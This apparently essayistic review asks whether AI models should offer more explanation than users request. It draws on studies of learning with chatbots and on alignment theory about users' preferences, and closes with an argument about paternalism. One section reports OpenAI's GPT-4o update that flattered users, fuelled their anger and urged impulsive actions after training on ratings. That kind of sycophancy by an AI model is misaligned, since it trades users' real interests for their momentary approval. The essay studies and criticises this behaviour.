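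An assistant that followed the student's instructions literally might reply "0.0917", which is correct but less useful if the practice paper asks for a percentage. An assistant aligned with her intentions would give the answer in the form she needs, but it would still leave out the explanation, because she meant it when she said she didn't want one. An assistant aligned with values would do what is morally right according to the individual or society. This would matter if the question came from a graded take-home exam, where even the bare answer might help her cheat.

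Gabriel finds problems with every target. People reveal preferences for things that harm them, and people who have had little may learn to expect little. Informed preferences avoid some mistakes, but a developer can't observe them and has to infer them by correcting observed preferences according to some rule. A well-informed person may also want to do harm. A person's well-being is an incomplete guide too, because something can be good for one person and unfair to others. Gabriel therefore favours principles that combine several of these considerations, such as following a person's directions within limits.

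*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because what a person clicks on may neither benefit them nor reflect their values. Developers can stop relying on revealed preferences and still use reward models. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that the same mathematical framework could serve any of Gabriel's targets with minor changes, depending on how developers learn the reward. Learning it from behaviour gives something like revealed preferences, while a method that tries to correct for people's biases aims at informed preferences.

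Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't be trained to target preferences. They point out that raters in RLHF usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they themselves want. On this view, developers should say openly that they are training towards a standard, and that standard should be the ideal of a good assistant.

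An assistant guided by what a person would want on reflection wouldn't assume it knows for certain what they want. It would help them make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and would recognize that their values can sometimes take priority over an immediate request. One standard of this type, in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is whether people would endorse their reliance on the model on reflection.

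This picture is attractive, but it doesn't determine how long an answer should be. A good assistant would respect both the student's instruction and her wish to understand statistics, and at 11:40 pm these conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in narrow settings where people know how to trade one value for another, such as mathematics homework or balancing correctness against verbosity. The student's request is close to such a case, as long as the assistant knows what she gains by giving up a longer answer.

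### Preferences about this answer

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea of "act-based" agents fits the choice of length more closely. *Corrigibility* (2017), which is about how people could stay in control of powerful AI systems, describes these agents as considering a person's short-term preferences, including preferences to stay well informed, to make better decisions and to be able to correct the system. Christiano has since explained that he means the preferences a person would have on reflection, so the agent doesn't just go by what the person says.

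The phrase *short-term preferences-on-reflection* combines two distinctions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a preference concerns the near future or a whole life. The other is how much thought has gone into it.

| | Without further thought | After thinking it over |
|---|---|---|
| About tonight's answer | "Just the answer." | The answer and two sentences, if the topic is likely to come up |
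| About her life | "I want to be a nurse." | Whatever she would conclude after years of reflection |

Christiano's notion is in the top right. The assistant considers what the student would want from this answer on reflection, and leaves decisions about her career to her.

Christiano uses "short-term" to describe what a preference is about, and the reasons for it can still involve the future. The student can prefer a particular answer tonight because of what it will do for her tomorrow. An assistant with this aim therefore wouldn't have to give people sweets just because they would enjoy them for the next ten minutes.

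What a person would want on reflection is a suitable standard for length because length is a property of a single answer. The assistant needs only a few facts about the student's situation, not a theory of what makes her life go well, so Sobel's objection is much weaker here. Mistakes are also fairly easy to fix, because she can ask for a missing explanation or skip an unwanted one, as long as the short answer doesn't mislead her.

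*Corrigibility* argues that a system doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them. Predicting whether someone wants two more sentences is harder, because reasonable people differ on how much detail they want. An assistant making that prediction would have less information to rely on than the systems Christiano had in mind.

The student may also have more than one preference on reflection. She might prefer the reply with the explanation, but she might also prefer an assistant that does what she tells it, because she doesn't want to argue with software at midnight. She explicitly said "Just the answer", so adding the explanation anyway would begin to raise the problem of paternalism. If she had asked the question without that instruction, the second preference wouldn't be a reason to leave the explanation out.

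Looking at one answer at a time can also miss effects that build up. Suppose she asks 100 such questions in a term and each explanation would take two minutes to read, or three hours and 20 minutes in total. No single explanation makes much difference to whether she learns statistics, so she could reasonably skip each one and still regret having skipped them all. She could avoid that regret by reflecting on how the assistant should answer her throughout the term, but the assistant would find it harder to guess her answer to this broader question.

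The assistant could ask the user what she would want on reflection instead of guessing. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that helps people work out their preferences through conversation. In the larger of two studies, 21 people watched a simulated character gather apples near other characters' orchards and said whether it was behaving respectfully. They then discussed their judgements with a language model, which proposed features they might be relying on and suggested others to consider. Across both studies (30 participants), a model given a record of the conversation predicted people's judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than one built without the reflective dialogue.

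The conversation may have changed participants' preferences as well as uncovered them, because they judged the test scenarios afterward. Blair and colleagues would probably not see this as a flaw, since they think people often construct their preferences by reflecting. The bigger problem for the student is time, because a conversation about how much she wants to know about disease tests would take longer than reading why the answer is 9%.

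## What people learn from AI answers and explanations

The two sentences explaining why the answer is about 9% would be worth reading at 11:40 pm if they helped the student solve the next problem. Her rating of the answer wouldn't show whether they did. To find out what people learn from an assistant, researchers have to test them afterwards without it.

### Three tests of understanding

Here, understanding an idea means being able to recall it later, use it in a new case and notice mistakes about it, all without help. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A week after reading the explanation, the student may still recall that she has to count the healthy people who test positive. To see whether she can use the idea, a teacher could ask her about the same test at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients there, 90 of the 100 who are ill test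 positive, and so do 81 of the 900 who are well. A positive result there means a 53% chance of disease, so a student who remembers only "about 9%" will get the question wrong. To see whether she can notice mistakes, the teacher could show her a solution that puts the chance at 90% because the test detects 90% of cases.

The student can finish the task by writing "about 9%" on the practice paper and get the mark, yet fail all three tests. Comparing ordinary marks doesn't show how AI affects learning either. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students score much higher on assignments they can do with AI than on supervised exams without it, but the two also differ in format, timing and stakes. A fairer comparison would give the same exam to students who learned with AI and students who learned without it.

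### The feeling of having learned

Developers can easily ask people whether an answer taught them something. But *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that users will often rate an assistant highly for saving them effort or making them feel capable, and that these ratings may be a poor measure of whether their abilities are growing.

An experiment from before chatbots shows that people can misjudge how much they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to either lectures from experienced, highly rated instructors or active classes that alternated between group work and feedback from the instructor. Both groups covered the same content and got the same handouts. Students in the active classes learned more than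 the lecture students but rated their own learning lower.

The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* describes follow-up interviews in which students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Deslauriers says a brilliant lecture makes people feel they are learning, although they may not remember it an hour later. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of learning.

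Other studies suggest that people's feeling of having learned is unreliable, but not always wrong in the same direction. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little, though the classes may have differed in other ways. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, found instead that medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because people with that much education are better at judging their own learning.

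A clear, well-organized answer from an assistant resembles a good lecture and might create the same false impression. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged than before, but did worse on a test than students who used traditional study methods.

### Finishing the exercises without learning the method

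*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured task performance and learning in nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. About 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem required much the same idea as a practice problem.

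The researchers assigned each class to practise with only notes and a textbook, or to also use either a plain chatbot or one designed as a tutor. Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reproduces their instructions. The plain chatbot's instructions were to help with the problem and do as the student asked. The tutor's were to ask for the student's own work first, reveal as little as possible, add more if the student still struggled, and never give the full solution. The tutor also had the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

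| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The chatbot groups' scores are the first group's average plus each chatbot's estimated effect. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did no better on the exam than those who had only their notes. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have seemed excellent for learning.

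The students misjudged their own results too. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less than other students or done worse in the exam. Those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they hadn't.

Bastani and colleagues argue that the plain chatbot did harm mainly because students copied its answers. Its mistakes could also have done harm, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. But if students had absorbed its faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems too. Errors in reasoning lowered their scores on the practice problems but had no clear effect on the exam. Errors in arithmetic lowered practice scores about as much as errors in reasoning, even though students who were reading the solutions should have found arithmetic mistakes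 easier to spot.

Their figures support this explanation but don't rule out the other one. On problems the chatbot always got right, the estimated loss on the exam was 3.5 percentage points, about two-thirds of the overall loss. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the true loss could be zero. Today's assistants can solve school problems like these reliably, which removes the errors but also makes copying more attractive.

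Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss when the assistant could do the whole task correctly. They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio before. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. All of them could search the web, and a random half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full code if asked.

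Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they understood the concepts and could read and find errors in code that used the library. People who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People with AI had finished the task slightly sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

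The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors came from misusing the library's main concepts, so people had to understand the concepts to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this is partly why the programmers without AI learned more.

Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. The group without AI reported learning more, and it had. About a quarter of all participants left comments, and some of those in the AI group said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid closer attention or asked for more detailed explanations.

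During the task, participants wanted to get the code working, but afterwards some wished they had learned more. The flat $150 payment and the instruction to finish quickly had encouraged them to hurry. They also knew by then that there was a quiz, so their regret doesn't show that they would want explanations at work, where they might never be tested on the library.

### Asking for the answer and asking why

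Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six styles.

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
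| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The people in the first and fourth rows both began by having the assistant write the code. Those who then asked questions about the code took four or five minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. People who asked only about concepts fixed their own mistakes quickly, so they finished almost as fast as those who handed over all the work.

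These differences are large, but they don't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. The researchers assigned people to work with or without AI, but those with it chose how to use it. Someone who asks how the library works may be a better programmer, or more interested in the library, and would have done better anyway. The 86% average also comes from only two people. The table implies that people with AI averaged about 51%, so those without it must have averaged about two-thirds. Most of the people who asked for explanations therefore did about as well as people without AI.

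One participant asked for "a really brief overview of the general idea". This was a request for depth in few words, so an assistant that chose only depth or only brevity would have ignored half of it.

An older experiment provides stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled what each participant saw. Gajos and Mamykina (*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, 2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each nutrition fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat, came up in three questions. People answered the first without help, the second with help and the third without help again. The "AI" was simulated and always correct, and each of its explanations was one short sentence.

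They measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

improvement = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

So someone who went from 50% to 67% would have improved by 0.34. (If a score fell, the researchers divided the change by the first score instead.) The table shows the results of three experiments with different participants, 740 in all. The last column shows how much the same people improved on facts where they were told only "Correct" or "Not quite" after answering.

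| Help from the simulated AI | With help | Later, without help | Later, after "Correct" or "Not quite" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommended answer and an explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, but after people had made a first choice | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| An explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only the explanation without a recommended answer led to clearly more learning than the condition in the last column. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who saw a recommended answer could accept it without thinking about the explanation, while people who saw only "Avocados are a significant source of fat" had to work out what it meant for the two meals in front of them.

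The researchers never compared the three kinds of help directly in one experiment, so other differences between the experiments might have affected the results. For example, green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid, but the third experiment's result held when the researchers repeated it with volunteers only. The final questions came within minutes, so the experiments didn't measure what people remembered a week later.

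The second row is also hard to explain by effort alone. People had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, which should have made them think, but they didn't learn. In another condition, used in all three experiments, people chose an answer, found out whether it was right and then read the same explanation. They learned well, with a later improvement of between 0.32 and 0.35. People in both conditions tried first and then saw nearly the same information, but the results differed.

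Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own answers more carefully than optional advice from an AI, or trust the feedback more because it seems to come from human experts. Whatever the reason, making people attempt a question first doesn't guarantee they will learn from what they read next.

Seeing a full solution doesn't always prevent learning either. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people studied mathematics with help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help, which included worked solutions, improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. This fits the evidence that beginners benefit from worked examples. The results may differ from those of the Turkish students because people used the solutions differently. Someone who reads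 a solution to help solve the next problem has a reason to follow the steps that someone copying the last line doesn't have.

### Finding things out instead of reading a summary

People who look something up themselves have to decide which sources to read and how the information fits together. An assistant can do most of this for them. Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants to test what people lose as a result (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*).

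*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn about planting a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. In the second, 1,979 people all received the same results, some as a list of linked websites and some as a summary like ChatGPT's. This helped rule out the possibility that one tool had simply found better information.

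People who read summaries in these experiments spent less time learning and said they learned fewer new things. They also wrote shorter advice that was less original and more like everyone else's. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from found it less helpful, informative and trustworthy when its writers had used AI.

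Writing advice for a friend is closer to using knowledge than to remembering it, but none of these measures shows whether the participants could have solved a new gardening problem or spotted a bad suggestion. Shorter advice isn't necessarily worse, and some of the difference in the evaluators' ratings may reflect length, since raters often prefer longer text. The participants had little reason to make an effort, because their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice and most of the friends were imaginary. Hedrih notes that later experiments found the same effect with topics that mattered personally to their participants.

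Even so, the results make it doubtful that having more information available will be enough to make people learn more. Melumad and Yun found that people who read AI summaries reported shallower knowledge even when the summaries came with live web links.

### Tools built for teaching

Even AI tools meant for learning have had very different results in medical and health education. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 studies of personalized learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants, and found an average gain in theoretical knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations. The researchers' predicted range for a new study ran from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A new tool could therefore make students learn less, despite the average gain.

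More direct comparisons between designs also leave much uncertain. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a learning environment with simulated scenarios, using material from the bar exam. People who used it learned 0.56 standard deviations more than people with a plain assistant (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.82), so it may have been no better than the teacher. Much of the benefit might come from having an assistant teach, rather than from the simulated scenarios.

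### Does a longer answer teach more?

None of these experiments changed only the length or only the depth of a chatbot's answer and then tested what people understood, and published experiments that do so are hard to find. This gap is surprising, since developers control both and could test them easily.

In each of the existing experiments, something besides answer length also differed. In the Turkish school, the tutor revealed less at first, but it also had the correct solutions and would not reveal them. Its students sent more messages, so they may have read more text in total than students with the plain chatbot. Shen and Tamkin's programmers chose their own questions, and those who asked for explanations probably got longer answers, but they also wanted to know more. Melumad and Yun compared summaries with websites, which people had to search, select and combine themselves.

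*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of experiments that recorded where people looked, reports that in one experiment, people who watched educational videos did better on an immediate test if they also had an AI-generated text summary or mind map. This shows that adding a summary can help, but not whether a long summary helps more than a short one. The benefit may have come from seeing the same material presented twice rather than from the added length.

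A proper test could give people one of three answers to the same question. The first would give the correct answer and the reason in about 40 words. The second would add worked examples and conditions, for a total of about 200 words. The third would instead add only repetition and background to reach the same length. If the second taught more than the first but the third didn't, the gain would come from the added depth rather than the length. Researchers would need to record reading time and test people a week later on new cases and on finding mistakes. They should also run the test with and without a task to finish, because people with a deadline may skip everything after the first sentence.

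Until someone runs such a test, the case that longer answers teach more is weak. People learned from the nutrition explanations, which were only a sentence long. The display that taught people more also had less text, because it left out the recommended answer. In the textbook experiments, people remembered the main ideas about equally well from much shorter versions. Length still matters, though, because some ideas take much more than one sentence to explain well.

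The evidence that explanations help is stronger. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people who learned only whether they were right improved less than those who also read why. But the same explanation taught people little or nothing extra when it came with a recommended answer, so showing people an explanation isn't enough to teach them much.

How much people learn seems to depend most on what they do with the explanation. They learned when they had to apply it to reach an answer, and the programmers who did well asked questions about the code or solved their own errors. The effort has to go into connecting the explanation to the problem. Shen and Tamkin found that people who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it, but their quiz scores were not notably different.

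This is the most plausible reading of the results, but it isn't established. The experiments that assigned people to different kinds of help didn't measure effort directly, and the one that recorded how people worked didn't assign them to a way of working. The reading also may not apply equally to everyone. When Gajos and Mamykina gave people only an explanation, those who enjoy thinking hard improved by 0.39 and the others by 0.26.

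Adding two sentences after "about 9%" might therefore teach the student less than their content suggests, because once she has the number she can finish the question without reading them. She would probably learn more if she used the same two sentences to work out the number herself, or went on to try the question about the clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. Both would take longer than reading, and at 11:40 pm she had asked for just the answer.

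## The argument for sometimes offering more than the user asked for

The student at 11:40 pm asked for just the answer. There is a simple argument that an assistant should sometimes offer people like her more than that:

1. What users reward in the moment sometimes differs from what they would endorse on reflection.
2. An assistant can often tell when this is happening.
3. In those cases, more depth would improve the user's understanding.
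4. Offering it does not wrong the user and costs little.

So assistants should sometimes offer depth that ratings don't reward.

The conclusion is only that assistants should sometimes offer more than the user asked for, so a few exceptions to a premise don't refute the argument. But all four premises have to hold for the same requests. If people regret taking flattering advice about relationships, and explanations help students with statistics, those facts don't show that an assistant should have said more in any particular answer.

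### Approval now and regret later

The largest study relevant to the first premise is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The researchers examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level.

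Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In one common pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent its wording unchanged.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later said "it wasn't me". But people who had come to believe something false still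 gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

The drop in ratings after people acted is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs up. They also compared ratings from different people, not one person's earlier and later ratings. The higher ratings for potentially harmful conversations don't have the first problem, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

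Hindsight feedback can correct a mistake only if the person has discovered it, as the people with false beliefs show. A student who was told that a p-value of 0.03 means "a 3% chance of luck" might still approve of that answer a month later if nothing had contradicted it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reinforce the pattern. They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring ones. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model didn't favor such replies, as users seemed to, but training an assistant with it wouldn't have taught the assistant to avoid them either.

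In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, by adding a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

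OpenAI's usual tests of the GPT‑4o update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' reactions. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

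Both cases concern flattery and dependence, so they bear on length only by analogy. Like flattery, a short answer can be pleasant at the time and may leave a person worse prepared later. But people may not realize they are being flattered, whereas anyone can see that an answer is one line long, even if they can't tell whether it left out something important.

More direct evidence about length suggests that people often want more in the moment. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, while 7% asked for shorter ones. Medical answers are a clearer example of ratings diverging from what is good for people. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers judges preferred were longer but scored lower on the qualities most important for safety.

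The first premise is therefore plausible, but it doesn't always favour saying more. Someone who liked a 600-word medical answer might, on reflection, have preferred 60 words that included the one warning they needed. The argument is strongest if "depth" means reasons and conditions a person can use, rather than length, since people already rate longer answers higher.

### What one message reveals

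The assistant usually sees only a message and perhaps the conversation before it, so it can't see whether the person is standing at a bus stop, has an exam tomorrow or has asked a friend the same question. Even a fairly good guess about who wants more depth can therefore be wrong most of the time.

Suppose 20% of the people who ask a certain question would want an explanation on reflection. Suppose also that the assistant identifies 70% of them but mistakenly includes 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 people, it adds an explanation for 140 who would want it and 160 who wouldn't. More than half of its explanations go to people who wouldn't want them, although it is much better than chance at identifying those who would.

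Knowing more about the person could improve the guess. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people who had asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings. Requests in the same conversation, which people wrote after rating it, had no detectable relationship with the weight they gave length there. Remembering past requests might therefore help an assistant, but mainly to predict what a person rewards, which isn't always what they would endorse.

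Adapting to users' past behaviour can also favour what they want in the moment over what they would want on reflection. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that adapts to this behaviour will provide them, while one that aims to teach might give hints.

It may be better to ask people what they are trying to achieve. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, distinguish the long-term preferences people express from immediate desires they often regret, and favour serving the long-term ones. An assistant can use a stated goal, such as "I want to learn Python this year", without guessing at the person's character. But it still can't tell from that goal whether they want a Python lesson on an afternoon when their website is down.

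An assistant could also infer people's motives from a wider record of what they do on their computers. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which builds a system for inferring motives from behaviour, warns that such systems could enable surveillance and persuasion, and that people may be uncomfortable with how much can be inferred about them. Few people would accept those risks just to get answers of a better length.

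For many requests, though, the assistant needs to know less about the person than the second premise suggests. If someone's question contains a mistake, or the obvious short answer would be dangerous under common conditions, the assistant can tell from the question that the person needs more than they asked for. It can see that a proposed fix will delete the wrong file without guessing whether the person wants to become a better programmer. The second premise is much more plausible in these cases than when the assistant has to guess what someone will wish they had learned.

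### Depth that people can use

Even if the assistant correctly identifies someone who would want more depth, that person may not read the extra material or may be confused by it. The learning experiments suggest that explanations help when people use them to work something out, and that people often don't use them that way when they already have the answer.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) adds a reason for caution about longer replies. In real conversations between students and an AI tutor, each additional 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student's next turn showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds that the student was confused again. If half of students would otherwise have shown understanding, 20% lower odds would mean that about 44% did.

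This doesn't prove that the extra words did harm, because a tutor may write more when a student has a harder problem. But replies that explained an idea in concrete terms were associated with better understanding, even after the researchers accounted for length. That fits the distinction between depth and length, though again the researchers didn't control what students saw.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that, in conversations about finance, the effect of length seemed to depend on how densely an answer packed in information. People were less likely to need clarification after a longer answer when density was low, but more likely to need it when density was high. Someone who asks what an index fund is may benefit from a second sentence, but a fifth paragraph of fees, tax rules and historical returns may only raise more questions.

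Extra text can also mislead by making an answer seem more reliable, as it did when people gained confidence from longer explanations that were no more accurate. So the third premise is not true of additions in general, but it is more plausible for small, specific ones, such as a reason that will help with the next case or a condition that changes what the person should do.

### When helping becomes paternalism

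In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill objected to interfering with adults for their own good and thought that only the protection of other people could justify exercising power over an adult against their will. In a passage that Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism*, Mill denies that anyone has the right to tell an adult how to run his own life.

Suppose a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he doesn't speak their language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) explains that a *soft paternalist* would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him. A *hard paternalist* would sometimes stop him even then.

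The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view, which holds that when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out a mistake in their reasoning, but must respect the voluntary choice they then make. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) quotes Feinberg's rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a temporary intervention is necessary.

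If the student at 11:40 pm says she wants just the answer because the topic isn't on the exam, but the syllabus she uploaded shows that it is, the assistant can point this out. If she still wants just the answer, Feinberg's view gives the assistant no reason to insist on more. Her tiredness doesn't change this, because a rule that treated every tired person's choice as involuntary would let an assistant overrule most people every night.

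The encyclopedia defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will benefit the other person. Giving people information normally isn't paternalistic, because it leaves the choice to them. So an unrequested explanation may be tedious without being paternalistic. But the encyclopedia describes withholding information as a clear case of interference when the person has a right to it.

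The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a milder kind of paternalism that leaves people free to choose. A *nudge* steers people towards an option without removing the others, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan they can leave. By their standard, nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, divides the cases into three groups. In the first, people already know what they want, and the nudge helps them get it, as a GPS helps a driver reach a destination. If someone tells an assistant that they want to understand their own code, explanations help them in the same way. In the second, people want help with self-control. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control issue.

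The third group is harder. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She likes it, but if her employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that instead. An assistant's users might likewise come to approve of whichever default they got, long answers or short ones, so their approval alone couldn't justify it.

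Sunstein accepts that the employer can't choose between the two plans by relying on people's own judgment. The employer then has to look more directly at what improves people's lives, or at what well-informed people choose for themselves. But the standard of people's own judgment still rules out a plan that Mary would dislike.

Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the standard. One covers people who acknowledge a self-control problem, which Sugden thinks is uncommon. The other relies on hidden preferences that people supposedly have beneath their mistakes, and Sugden considers it plainly paternalistic. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never denied being paternalists. The standard is meant to limit what paternalists may do, mostly allowing them to correct people's means but not their ends.

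Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, draws a related distinction between judging people mistaken by a standard within their own point of view, which can include their ideal self, and judging them by a standard wholly outside it. An assistant that explains probability to a student because she wants to pass relies on her own standard, while one that explains it because every citizen ought to understand it relies on someone else's. The two explanations might be identical, but she could dismiss only the first by saying that she has already passed.

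### The case for answering only the question

An adult who asks a short question has decided how much time to give it, knowing what else they have to do that day. If they want more, they can just type "Why?" The assistant's unrequested guess about what they would want on reflection is less informed than their own choice.

Unrequested depth also takes time from everyone who receives it, including those it doesn't help. If an assistant with a billion users added 50 words to one answer per person per day, each user would spend 12 seconds reading them at 250 words a minute. Across all users, that adds up to more than three million hours a day.

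The scale also gives a few people at an AI company unusual influence, because they can apply a mistaken idea of what is good for people to a billion users at once, while a teacher's mistake affects one classroom. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours AI that supports human flourishing, acknowledges that it is unclear who has the standing to define flourishing and who a company would answer to if its system failed. Ratings at least come from users, so a company that ignores them because it expects people to be grateful later is discarding some of the best evidence that it might be wrong.

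An assistant's developer may also have a financial reason to believe that people need more. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when people would be better off with less. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) counts users' time and attention among the interests that assistants put at risk, and warns of responses designed to keep people engaged. When an assistant ends an answer with "Would you like to know the mistake most people make here?", the user can't tell whether the question is meant to help them or keep them talking.

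These objections are strong, but the one about follow-up questions depends on people knowing they have something to ask. Someone who gets a plain "yes" about combining two medicines may not know to ask about the dose, so it doesn't help them that a follow-up would be easy.

The objection about companies' influence applies to short answers too, because a company that makes its assistant brief is applying its own idea of a good answer to a billion people. Thaler and Sunstein argue that any arrangement of options makes some choices more likely, so whoever arranges them can't be entirely neutral. The company still isn't entitled to do whatever it likes, since it can choose the less intrusive of two defaults and let people change it.

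A company whose assistant offers more than users asked for can still use ratings. It can compare them with tests of what people understood, or with ratings from people who have since used the answer. If users dislike an explanation, don't learn from it and don't value it later, the company should remove it, even if it meant well.

To address the conflict of interest, *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that assistants act as *fiduciaries*, a legal term for people such as lawyers who must put a client's interests before their own. The company could still want people to use its product, but not against their interests. The paper argues that a fiduciary should advise people without becoming their moral authority, in response to the worry that such an assistant would refuse to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy.

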